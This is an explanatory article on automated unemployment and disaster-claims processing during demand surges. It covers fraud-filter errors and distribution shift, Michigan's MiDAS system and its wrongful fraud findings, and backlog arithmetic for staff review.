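# Automated benefits, claims and fraud systems in disasters and demand surges

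## What a surge does to an automated claims system

Government agencies and insurers use software to process applications for money, including unemployment benefits, disaster aid and flood insurance payments. The software compares each application with other records, looks for signs of fraud, and then either releases payment or stops it until somebody has checked. The person who applies is the claimant, and the formal decision on the application (eligible, ineligible or fraudulent) is a determination. In ordinary times the software clears many claims by itself and staff work through the rest. A pandemic, hurricane or recession can cause a demand surge, a rise in claims far beyond what the system and its staff normally handle.

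Much of the public evidence on such surges comes from unemployment insurance in the United States, which auditors and legislatures examined closely after 2020. The country has 53 separate schemes, one each for the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), each jurisdiction sets its own detailed rules within broad federal requirements and pays benefits largely out of state payroll taxes. A separate federal tax covers most of the administrative costs, and the US Department of Labor oversees all 53 schemes.

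Congress has added temporary benefits in recessions nine times since 1958, and the state agencies have to deliver those too. In March 2020 it created several at once. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) paid workers whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out, such as the self-employed, and at first relied largely on claimants' own word that they qualified. Another programme added $600 a week for anyone entitled to at least $1 of benefit. The federal government funded these programmes, but the states had to check the claims.

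### The path of a claim

Michigan's procedure before the pandemic, which the accounting firm Deloitte reconstructed in a review published by the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020), shows the usual order of events. When a claimant filed, the agency compared their personal details with Social Security records and, if they had given a driver's licence number, with the state's licence records. That evening, a program called Fraud Manager screened the claim against six main criteria, including one for suspicious bank routing numbers. Each criterion was a fraud filter, a rule or model that marks a claim as suspicious. If the records did not match or a filter marked the claim, the system placed a hold on it, which stopped payment until a check was complete, and the agency wrote to the claimant for proof of identity.

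Meanwhile, the employer has ten business days to dispute the claim. The claimant then certifies each week that they are still eligible, and the system releases the money if no issues remain unresolved. In Deloitte's worked example, a worker whose job ended on 31 January 2020 and who filed on the last day allowed, 21 February, could expect payment no earlier than 6 March, even if every check found no problems.

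Claims that the software cannot clear go to staff for manual review. In California, about 40% of applications needed this review, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). An application could be sent to review just because it gave a middle initial where the driver's licence gave the full middle name. A mismatch in work history almost always delayed payment by at least 21 days, and often longer. If an employer contested the claim, staff at the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) interviewed both sides, which in some cases took months.

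After the agency issues its determination, a claimant or employer who disagrees can appeal to an administrative law judge. Judges overturned the agency's determination in about half of appeals by workers in California, compared with less than a quarter in the rest of the country.

The automated steps on this path can absorb many more claims at little extra cost, but the interviews, document checks and hearings cannot. If a filter sends a fixed share of claims to staff, a tenfold rise in claims will give them ten times as much work.

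### More claims, different claimants, new attackers

Michigan's unemployment rate rose from about 3.6% in February 2020 to 24.0% in April. The state's first estimate for April, from Michigan Labor Market Information, was 22.7%, or 1,048,000 people out of work; Moody on the Market, a local news site, reported the upward revision a month later. Between 15 March and 23 October the state received about 3.8 million claims, more than in the previous six years combined. The department's covering letter to the Deloitte review gives a narrower count of 2.8 million "unique claims". The national unemployment rate in April was 14.7%, and 43 states had historically high rates (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *43 states at historically high unemployment rates in April 2020*, 2020).

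Volume is the most visible part of a surge. California regularly processed more than 400,000 new claims a week in the spring and summer of 2020. By the following winter the number had settled at about 200,000, still five times normal, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021). The earlier volume was therefore at least ten times normal, and federal officials also described a tenfold increase nationally. If the surge had brought only more claims of the familiar kind, it would still have been a serious problem of staff, telephones and computing capacity.

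The claimants were also different, because PUA covered people whom the states had never had to assess. A self-employed hairdresser has no employer to confirm a dismissal and no wage record filed by an employer with the state, so checks that depend on those records can't show whether her claim is valid. Some checks on ordinary employees weakened too. Michigan officials doubted that they could usefully contact employers while so many offices were shut.

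Organised fraud began within weeks. On 14 May 2020 the US Secret Service warned states that a ring was filing claims with stolen personal data, much of it belonging to first responders, government personnel and school employees. Fraudulent claims could also bring in much more money than before. In Michigan the largest possible first payment to a new claimant rose from $1,448 before the pandemic to more than $19,000 by late July, because of the weekly supplement and because claims could now be backdated by months. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022) describes one claimant in its sample who had filed from a three-bedroom house that was also the address on 90 other claims. Auditors used shared addresses and emails to link that claimant to 235 other claims in three states, 87 of which had paid out about $1.57 million in total.

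A remedy for one of these three changes may do nothing for another. Extra staff can reduce a backlog, but they cannot use wage records to check a claimant who has none. A model that handles self-employed claimants well may still fail to stop a fraud ring that uses complete stolen identities. During the event, though, the changes are hard to tell apart. New PUA claims in California jumped unexpectedly in August and early September 2020, and a count of claims could not show how much of the jump was hardship and how much was theft. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the risk of improper payments also rose because states had to set up new programmes quickly under unprecedented demand. Improper payments are those that should not have been made or were for the wrong amount, whether through fraud or error.

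### How the claims shift

Agencies build and tune fraud filters on past claims. Distribution shift occurs when new claims differ from those past claims, or when the same features no longer indicate the same things. It takes several forms, and a surge can produce all of them.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of claims without a change in how likely a claim with given features is to be fraudulent. Suppose a state has built a fraud filter mostly on claims from factory and construction workers, and a lockdown brings in claims from waiters and care workers with two or three part-time jobs each. This is covariate shift if a claim with three employers and uneven wages is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before. The filter can still perform badly because it was built on few claims from such people. Even an accurate filter may flag many more claims if the new claimants have features that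 already warranted review.

In label shift, the share of claims that are fraudulent changes, but fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before. This would happen if a gang sent in ten times as many copies of the same forgery. The fraud share rose in 2020. In California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan, official estimates put fraud at 2.8% of payments over the three years before the pandemic, while the Inspector General's auditors put it at 13.8% of the dollars paid between late March and September 2020.

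This was not pure label shift, however, because the increase in fraud seems to have come mostly from the new programme rather than evenly across the caseload. The auditors judged 22 of 98 sampled PUA claims likely to be fraudulent, against 3 of 116 regular claims. The rate for regular claims, about 2.6%, was close to the old level. The samples are small and the earlier estimate came from a different audit, so the comparison shows where the fraud was more reliably than how much there was.

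Concept drift means that the same features come to indicate something else. Before 27 March 2020, a person with no recent wages on record was normally ineligible for unemployment benefits. After that date, many of the people Congress had decided to pay had no recent wages on record. Similarly, an employer's silence about a claim was weak evidence in January that the claim was in order, but in April it might only mean that nobody was in the office to open the post. A model trained on 2019 claims would misjudge both signals, however many claims it was trained on, because the new relationships did not exist in 2019.

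Strategic shift happens when fraudsters adapt to an agency's checks. The filter is itself a cause of the change, whereas a lockdown changes the mix of claimants whatever filter an agency uses. Evermore and Parker (2026), in *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity*, surveyed state agencies and received valid responses from 34. The agencies described fraudsters opening accounts well before using them, inventing employers, trying to get around identity verification, and using artificial intelligence. They also said that better detection tended to uncover more fraud without reducing the number of attempts. These are self-reports from agencies that also want sustained funding for this work, and the survey does not measure how fast the tactics change. The pattern is still plausible, and it implies that a filter retrained on last month's fraud will not stay effective for long.

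### Two ways to be wrong

A fraud filter produces a false positive when it marks a legitimate claim as fraudulent (or, more broadly, as ineligible), and a false negative when it misses a fraudulent claim. The table gives invented but realistic counts for 10,000 claims, 3% of them fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent claims | 240 | 60 (false negatives) | 300 |
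| Legitimate claims | 485 (false positives) | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

This filter catches 80% of the fraud and leaves 95% of honest claimants alone. Of the 725 claims it flags, 240 are fraudulent, so its precision, the share of flagged claims that are in fact fraudulent, is about 33%. About two-thirds of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, because honest claimants far outnumber fraudulent ones. If the number of claims rises tenfold and nothing else changes, precision stays at 33%, but the number of honest people flagged rises from 485 to 4,850.

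What happens to people whose claims are flagged depends on the next step. An examiner may briefly review the claim. The flag may instead stop payments outright, as when California froze 1.1 million claims, more than half of which proved legitimate. It may also lead to an accusation without anyone reading the file, as happened under Michigan's earlier MiDAS system.

The two kinds of mistake cause two harms, paying the wrong people and refusing or delaying payment to the right ones. The first gets more attention, and fraud is only part of it. In the four states that the Inspector General's auditors tested, an estimated $30.4 billion of $71.7 billion in pandemic benefits (42.4%) was improper, while likely fraudsters received $9.9 billion. Michigan had the highest improper rate of the four, at 67.9%, but a fraud rate of only 3.9%. The main reason was that the state at first did not require PUA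 claimants to certify that they were able and available to work. Payments without that certification counted as improper even if the claimant would have qualified. The auditors chose these states partly because they looked risky, and did not extend the percentages to the whole country.

Wrongful denials of unemployment claims were common well before the pandemic. The main measure comes from a continuing audit in which trained investigators reconstruct samples of paid and denied claims (U.S. Department of Labor, *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*). The National Employment Law Project's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) divides the grounds for denial into three groups: past earnings or hours, the way the job ended, and continuing conditions such as availability for work. For denials over how the job ended,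 the wrongful share rose from 7.6% in 2002 to 12.4% in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025). Across all denials, the wrongful share has ranged from 9% to 19% over ten years, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025). The federal government let states suspend the audit from April to June 2020, so its estimates have a gap at the height of the surge.

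In 2020, systems that paid out too freely were often neither quick nor generous to honest claimants. While the four states were losing billions, at least 6.2 million workers nationwide waited a month or more for pandemic-related benefits. In the year after the March 2020 legislation, 48 of the 53 agencies failed to pay regular claims on time.

California paid many claims that were probably fraudulent and rejected many that were valid. The auditors estimated that 19.2% of the pandemic benefits they examined there went to likely fraudsters. During the pandemic the state also disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, almost all because identity documents had not arrived or the department had not processed them in time. Each of its field offices was then holding an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of the disqualified workers appealed, and the appeals board overturned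 the department's action in 78% of those cases. That rate cannot be applied to all 3.4 million claims, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but more than 150,000 appeals succeeded.

Both failures occur because an identity check of this kind tests whether records agree and whether a claimant can produce papers on time, not whether the claimant is honest. A thief with a full set of stolen data can pass, while a genuine applicant may fail because of a middle initial or a letter that nobody opened. A team appointed by California's governor reported in September 2020 that the department's anti-fraud measures were delaying payments to all claimants and did not prevent fraud.

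## Deciding what the system may determine alone

Before a surge, an agency has to decide which determinations its software may issue without staff involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issue a finding of fraud, calculate the penalty and start collecting the money without anyone reading the file. When the agency later reviewed those findings, it reversed most of them.

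### Debts from the recession

The recession of the late 2000s left Michigan's unemployment agency short of money and open to criticism. The state's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3% (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). By late 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (de la Garza, *States' Automated Systems Are Trapping Citizens in Bureaucratic Nightmares*, 2020). The state's auditor general then found that staff had missed overpayments and fraud during the surge in claims. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) put the estimated cost at $260 million.

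The agency also relied on a 30-year-old mainframe. According to Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency wanted a replacement that would pay only people who qualified, respond faster to claims, and save enough work to cut more than 400 employees, about a third of the staff. The project took 26 months and cost over $44 million. The software company Fast Enterprises built the system, and the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions managed the project and advised on fraud. CSG's advice included reversing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

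MiDAS succeeded by the measures the agency was watching, but those measures rise whether fraud accusations are right or wrong. In 2014 the agency opened 26,882 fraud cases, more than five times the usual number. The fund that receives penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A false accusation that ends in a penalty adds to both figures, so neither could have shown that the findings were bad.

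### From a discrepancy to garnished wages

Five claimants later sued over MiDAS, and *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest public account of how it worked. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules. The agency wrote the rules and Fast coded them.

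A case usually began when MiDAS compared employers' quarterly reports of each worker's pay with the weeks in which the same person had drawn benefits. The program flagged a claim if the person had both wages and benefits in one quarter. This is often innocent, since someone who loses a job in February and then draws benefits in March will have both in the first quarter of the year. Staff could also open a case by hand after an employer objected to a claim, for example because the claimant had resigned.

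The program then sent a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen paperless service received an email asking them to check their online account. The email did not mention fraud or eligibility, and they had 10 days to answer. The rest received a letter at their last known address and had 14 days. Because MiDAS searched back through six years of claims, many of these people had stopped claiming long before and had little reason to check their account. Letters often came back undeliverable, but the agency did not record in MiDAS that the addresses were out of date, so the program kept sending letters to them.

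The claimant's answer, or the lack of one, determined which path MiDAS followed through its logic tree. MiDAS usually issued the finding at night. In the file of one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, the entries that took her case from pending to closed were made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Each is marked "batch", meaning the program made the change automatically.

Two notices followed. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant. The other accused the claimant of misleading the agency on purpose, without giving the evidence. They had the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and neither mentioned the other. A third document listed the overpayments and the penalty, which was normally twice the overpaid sum for sums under $500 and four times for sums of $500 or more. Interest was 1% a month.

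The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that the program sent a demand for payment. If no money came, it arranged for the federal and state tax authorities to hand over the claimant's refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages. The agency collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk in this way between May 2014 and July 2016.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, received benefits from January to June 2013. Her former employer told the agency that she had left voluntarily. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not reply, and for that reason the agency, using MiDAS, found on 27 May 2015 that she had committed fraud. It required her to repay $7,095 and pay a penalty of four times that, $28,380. The court gives the total as $34,475, but the two amounts add up to $35,475.

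Cahoo's case is a complicated example of an agency failing to notify a claimant. She admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails, and her account shows 22 visits between the questionnaire and the finding, according to the district court's opinion refusing to certify a class in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. A federal appeals court gave such facts more weight in 2023, in the ruling that FindLaw published as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The judges noted that the questionnaire allowed claimants to add a statement and evidence, and that the four remaining plaintiffs had notices and several levels of appeal before they lost any money. They held that two supervisors had not broken clearly established law, but did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

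A claimant who read everything promptly could have objected before the agency took her money, but she would have had to infer from a vague email that something was at stake. Many people learned of the finding only after the appeal period had run out.

### How silence became intent

In Michigan, an overpayment counts as fraud only if the claimant caused it by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. Wage records can help show that an overpayment occurred, but they don't show what the claimant understood when she filled in a form. The district court found that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether anyone had intentionally misled the agency.

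The questionnaire was supposed to fill that gap. It asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, then asked them to choose from eight reasons why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Three of those answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had answered "no" to the first question: that they needed the money, that someone else had reported for them, and that someone else had filed the claim for them.

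None of the three answers establishes intent. Nearly everyone who has lost a job needs the money, including people who honestly believe they qualify. A claimant whose brother filled in the form may have said nothing false herself. Other answers, such as not having understood how to report earnings, did not trigger the logic tree's finding, so a dishonest claimant who chose carefully could avoid it.

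CSG had recommended cutting the number of answers that led to a finding of no fraud. It had also recommended adding a title that made clear the form concerned fraud, a statement of what the employer had reported, and the amount the claimant might owe. The agency's new form included none of these clarifications. It also dropped the old form's warning that failure to respond would lead to a finding of fraud.

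If people did not answer, the program found that they had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. Federal reviewers reported that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases they examined were based on an unreturned questionnaire. People fail to return forms because they have moved, are ill or frightened, or mistook the email for routine correspondence. Some are guilty and hope the matter will go away. Even if a claimant read the questionnaire in 2015 and ignored it, the agency could not infer from this what she intended when she reported her earnings in 2013. When examiners later reviewed the cases, they overturned every finding that was based on a failure to respond.

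### Facts the system did not have

Besides information about intent, MiDAS sometimes lacked claimants' weekly earnings. Claimants qualify for benefits week by week, but the wage reports cover a whole quarter. The agency asked employers to break the quarter's pay down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks, a method known as income spreading.

Suppose a worker earns $1,040 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. For the other eight weeks she draws $300 a week in benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer reports only her total pay for the quarter, $5,200. The formula divides that by 13 and assigns her $400 of pay in every week.

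| Weeks | Actual weekly pay | Weekly pay after spreading | Weekly benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 5 | $1,040 | $400 | none |
| 6 to 13 | $0 | $400 | $300 |

If $400 of pay rules out any benefit for that week, the worker now appears to have been overpaid $2,400 over eight weeks and to have hidden her wages in each of them. A fraud finding would add a $9,600 penalty, bringing the bill to $12,000 before interest. Both she and her employer reported accurately. The formula created the discrepancy by assigning pay to weeks when she had none.

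This formula also appears to have produced the figures for another plaintiff, Khadija Cole. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and that it had overpaid her by $362 in each. It demanded $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. The identical weekly figures are hard to explain as real wages, but her case does not show that the accusation was false, because she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

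The broadest description of the rule is in a summary of an earlier appeal, the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). According to the summary, MiDAS automatically found fraud if a claimant had earned income in a quarter but reported none for even one week of it. The court was relying on the plaintiffs' allegations at that stage. If the rule worked that way, it would have led to fraud findings against almost anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter and reported it correctly.

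CSG proposed income spreading for cases in which the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible earnings information. Two unanswered requests could therefore produce a fraud finding, because the system would use false averaged wages when the employer did not reply and infer intent when the claimant did not. The district court accepted averaging as a way to investigate an overpayment, but held that a fraud finding based only on a conflict with averaged pay "is neither fair nor impartial".

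Some records may also have been missing or damaged. Government Technology reported evidence of a fault in moving data from the old mainframe, citing judges' decisions in individual appeals and internal documents released under freedom of information law. Some data apparently never reached MiDAS, and some was so badly corrupted that staff could no longer reproduce it even in the old system. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the problem. Nobody has published a count of the cases affected, so the share of errors caused by this fault, if any, is unknown. Where data was missing or corrupted, an examiner would have had nothing reliable to check a finding against.

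### How often the findings were wrong

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a partial review that the agency carried out with the US Department of Labor in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the computer system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of them, and 20,965 turned out not to be fraud.

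The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the remaining 62,784 cases, in which the claimant had not appealed, and published the totals in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MIRS News Service, which covers Michigan politics, puts the overall number of reversals at 43,928. In an earlier, smaller review in 2015, the agency withdrew cases from a backlog awaiting hearings so that its own staff could re-examine them. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) reported that the agency upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of the cases reviewed.

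| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings not upheld |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases withdrawn from hearings, 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| Partial review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, 2017: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, 2017: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, 2017: all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% and 85% figures can both be correct. The 2016 review concentrated on cases that the computer had decided alone. If all 22,427 of those cases are among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the rest to reach 85% overall. The published figures do not confirm that the groups overlap completely. Applying 93% to the whole caseload is a mistake, however. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, for example, applies it to more than 60,000 determinations, for which the full review supports 70%.

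The 93% is the share of fraud findings in one large group of cases that did not hold up. Only 1,462 of the 22,427 did, a precision of about 6.5%. The invented fraud filter in the previous section had a precision of 33%, and it only marked claims for checking, whereas these were final determinations with penalties attached. The 93% does not measure how much real fraud MiDAS missed. It is also not the share of all claims that the agency got wrong, because most claimants never received a fraud finding.

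According to the agency, most claimants whose fraud findings were reversed in the full review had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 93% figure therefore does not mean that 93% of these people were entitled to all the money they received. In other cases, the agency found that the claimant had not earned the reported wages in the weeks she claimed. Since reviewers reversed every finding based on a claimant's silence, some reversals must reflect a lack of evidence more than proof of innocence. But a lack of evidence is enough to reverse an accusation of fraud, and the size of the penalty made a fraud finding much more expensive for the claimant than a mistaken overpayment. If Cahoo had been overpaid by mistake, she would have owed at most $7,095 plus any interest.

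Counts of people are less certain than counts of cases. The agency said that the cases in its full review involved 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case. The district court mentions 67,740 individuals, but this is probably a count of cases, because it is one more than the sum of the 62,784 reviewed cases and the 4,955 that claimants had already resolved on appeal.

### What staff added

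The agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which an investigator had taken part, about half the rate for findings the computer made alone. This is some evidence that people helped, but 44% is still a very poor result for a process with human investigators.

The comparison is rough because the agency kept changing which cases it put in each group. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) described more than 20,000 cases as decided by computer and roughly 28,000 as having some staff involvement. Three months later, the agency's numbers were 40,195 and 22,589. In court papers, it estimated that only about 14.8% of the determinations might have come from what the claimants' lawyers called auto-adjudication. The cases that reached investigators may also have already differed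 from the others, for instance because more of those claimants had replied.

The court record suggests why staff did not do better. An examiner could carry out any stage except producing the questionnaire, but had to apply the same logic trees as the program. With only a wage discrepancy, an unanswered questionnaire and a rule that treated no answer as fraud, an examiner had no more information about intent than the program had. In Michelle Davison's case, the file carries employees' names at every stage but one, and an examiner swore that he had decided the case himself with his manager's approval. The agency had sent the questionnaire to an address where Davison thought she no longer lived, and when she did not answer, it found fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

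A second difficulty is that people tend to go along with a computer's recommendation. Charette cites a system for rating veterans' disabilities that gave noticeably higher benefits than human raters would have. Staff overrode 2% of its 1.4 million ratings.

### Advice and objections

CSG had proposed to the agency that MiDAS draft a recommended decision for an examiner to review, rather than decide cases alone. An examiner who disagreed would send the case to a manager for approval. This design was flawed because it made agreeing with the computer easier than disagreeing. It was still better than full automation, since a person would have reviewed the logic tree's result before the agency imposed a penalty.

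Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, also objected. According to the district court's summary judgment opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, he testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear which director he told. Sharon Moffet-Massey, director from April 2014, said she had known of no real problem and that the system "did what we thought it was to do".

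James Harrison, a partner at Fast, made a similar point in the company's defence, telling de la Garza that the software worked as the state intended and that interpreting the law was not a vendor's job. He was probably right that the software worked as intended. The court record shows that MiDAS applied the rules the agency had supplied, so it could have passed a test against its specification. The fault was in the specification, and finding it would have required someone to compare the rules with the legal definition of fraud.

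In August 2015 Moffet-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The Labor Department was reviewing the agency at the time, and on 4 September one of the department's administrators wrote to her that an automated system could not make fraud determinations and that each one required a complete investigation, including a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations before the decision. Although the agency had already stopped making automatic decisions, she replied a week later that her staff had spent "countless hours" on the federal rules and had found no substantive limit on them.

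The department did not accept this. In a formal report of 13 November 2015, it found that Michigan had violated the federal law on administering unemployment benefits. Staff had not assessed credibility and intent before the agency found wilful misrepresentation, and the agency had calculated some overpayments from averaged wages. The questionnaires gave claimants too few ways to explain themselves, and neither the questionnaires nor the notices clearly stated why the agency was suspicious. The agency had also failed to track undeliverable email or to check systematically whether claimants had opened their accounts.

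Michigan's legislature then approved a bill on fraud determinations in December 2016, and the state now prohibits findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. According to Kohl, the state also cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment. Lawsuits and refunds followed over several years. Kohl adds that federal guidance from 2023 bars states from issuing determinations without human review.

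The word "solely" weakens Michigan's ban, because an agency could comply by having an employee confirm each finding on the same screen and by the same rule. Judging by the 44% reversal rate, many of those findings might later be overturned.

### A test for automation

MiDAS failed without a demand surge. It went live more than four years after the recession ended, and the recession contributed mainly by leaving a motive to recover money and a stock of old claims from people who had since moved. The important defects were all present in ordinary conditions. A rule treated a failure to reply as intent to defraud, a formula assigned wages to the wrong weeks, nobody checked addresses, and the measures of success improved with every false accusation. Mass layoffs would have made the defects worse, since more people would have lost jobs in mid-quarter and fewer employers would have had time to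 supply weekly figures. An agency can find defects like these before a surge by reading the rules and checking a sample of files.

The case suggests asking two questions before automating each decision. Does the system have every fact that the decision legally requires? Can the person affected respond before the decision takes effect? The table applies these questions to the steps MiDAS performed.

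| Step | Does the system hold every fact? | Can the claimant answer first? | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a claim because wages and benefits share a quarter | Yes | Unnecessary, provided the flag does not stop payment | Flag the claim automatically |
| Find an overpayment from weekly wages | Often, if the employer's figures are right | Only if the notice reaches her and explains the problem | Draft the finding and wait for a reply |
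| Find an overpayment from a quarterly total | No, the weeks are unknown | She can supply the missing weeks | Request weekly figures from both sides |
| Find fraud | No, because wage records do not show intent | Yes, but her silence proves nothing | Assemble the file for an examiner |
| Seize a refund or garnish wages | Only if it records a valid finding and delivery of the notice | Only if she knew of the finding in time | Stop if mail has come back |

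Manual review helps if the examiner can obtain facts that the program lacks, by telephoning the claimant, asking the employer about the missing weeks or reading an explanation in the claimant's own words. Without new facts, the review adds only a formal approval.

An agency can correct an overpayment without proving intent, which answers the objection that this test is too lenient because a guilty claimant can refuse to reply. If the weekly records are sound and the claimant has had a fair chance to respond, the agency can recover the principal and leave the accusation of fraud, with its penalty, to an examiner. This would take considerable staff time. The agency opened 26,882 fraud cases in 2014, or more than 100 every working day before any surge, and it had bought the software partly to manage with a third fewer people.

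## Working out how many claims staff must handle

An agency that leaves accusations and contested facts to its examiners has to know how many cases they can decide in a week. In a demand surge, the most important number is the referral share, the proportion of claims that the software sends to manual review. New examiners may need months of training, so an agency cannot quickly increase how many claims its staff can handle.

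### The backlog rule

The number of claims waiting for staff follows a simple rule:

next week's backlog = this week's backlog + (new claims × referral share) − staff capacity

The backlog cannot fall below zero, because staff cannot save up the spare hours of a quiet week.

Suppose an agency normally receives 40,000 claims a week and refers 40% of them, or 16,000, to staff who can review 25,000 a week. If claims rise to 100,000 a week, staff receive 40,000 and fall behind by 15,000 every week. After ten weeks, 150,000 claims are waiting, and a claim that joins the end of the queue will wait six weeks. If the agency referred only 20% of claims, staff would receive 20,000 a week during the same surge, and no backlog would form.

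| New claims a week | Referral share | Claims sent to staff | Share of capacity used | Backlog after ten weeks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40,000 | 40% | 16,000 | 64% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 40,000 | 160% | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 80% | 0 |

The break-even share is capacity divided by new claims, here 25,000 ÷ 100,000, or 25%. If an agency refers a larger share to staff, the backlog grows every week until claims fall. An agency that kept referring 40% would need 60% more trained staff to stop the backlog growing.

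The backlog also outlasts the surge. If claims return to 40,000 after ten weeks, staff can clear 9,000 old claims a week and will need almost 17 weeks to finish. If claims settle at 60,000 instead, staff can clear only 1,000 a week, and the old claims will take 150 weeks.

### Why waits climb before staff reach their limit

The rule uses weekly totals, so it predicts no waiting while referrals stay below capacity. In practice, claims arrive unevenly and some take far longer than others. An examiner who has nothing to do on Monday cannot use those hours when a batch arrives on Thursday.

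The simplest standard model of a queue assumes one examiner, claims that arrive independently at random, and handling times that are mostly short but occasionally very long (an exponential distribution). If the examiner is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before she starts on a claim is the average handling time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*). The average wait is four times the average handling time when she is busy 80% of the time, nine times at 90%, nineteen times at 95% and ninety-nine times at 99%. It rises steeply because she can only clear a backlog in her spare time, which is the fraction 1 − *u*, and halving that fraction roughly doubles the wait.

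Waits are shorter when many examiners share one queue, because a slow case occupies only one of them. Staff can also be busier before waits start to climb steeply. But this only works if any examiner can take any claim. California's main claims system had 153 separate work queues, and employees could open only the ones assigned to them. Experienced staff could often see a task on a claim that they knew how to resolve but weren't allowed to work on. Some of these restrictions guarded against fraud by employees, while others divided the work too finely.

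### California's shortfall

In July 2020 California's governor appointed a "strike team" to examine the state's Employment Development Department. Its chairs, Richardson and Pahlka (2020), reported in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* that the department received an average of 60,368 online claims a day in the week ending 22 August. The department sent 40% of them, or 24,147 a day, to staff, who had never completed more than 2,400 in a day in 2019 or 2020. Staff were therefore receiving about ten times as many claims as they could handle.

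Staff had little room to spare even before the pandemic. From November 2019 to January 2020, the department handled an average of 2,312 manual claims a day, 96% of the 2,400 maximum. Staff did not exceed that maximum in the summer of 2020 either, despite an enormous queue, which suggests that staff capacity, rather than a shortage of claims, set the limit. The Employment Development Department (2020) told the governor that it had begun the year with staffing suited to 3.9% unemployment.

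At August's volume, the break-even referral share was about 4%. The strike team proposed automating 94% of claims, which would leave 3,622 a day for staff. It said the department could complete that many, but by its own count this was 50% more than staff had ever managed. Manual identity checks caused 78% of referrals, and the team expected that automating them would raise the automated share to 91%, which would still leave staff about 5,400 claims a day. The 91% may be too high, because the system recorded only the first reason for each referral, and a claim that passed the new identity check might still be referred for another reason.

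The department had been cutting the share of claims it referred to staff. California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021) found that the software cleared only about 30% of claims by itself in the three months before the surge. Between March and September 2020 it cleared about 52% of online claims, partly because the department had relaxed its filing rules. The referral share therefore fell from roughly 70% to 48%, but the number of claims rose much faster. By November the department referred fewer than 10% of online claims to staff. However, people who failed the new identity check had to apply by telephone or on paper, which still took up staff time.

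According to the strike team, any claim that needed manual processing took the department at least 21 days to decide. If so, the share of late payments should roughly match the share of claims referred to staff, and the Legislative Analyst's Office did find that 30% to 50% of first payments took more than 21 days during the pandemic. The usual figure is 15% to 20%, and in the recession of the late 2000s it was about 25%. The State Auditor's figures are lower, with 20% of first payments late on regular claims filed from April to September 2020, compared with 12% in 2019. The auditor covered one programme over six months, whereas the Legislative Analyst's Office used a rolling average over a longer period, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. Even at the lower figure, more than 800,000 people waited over three weeks.

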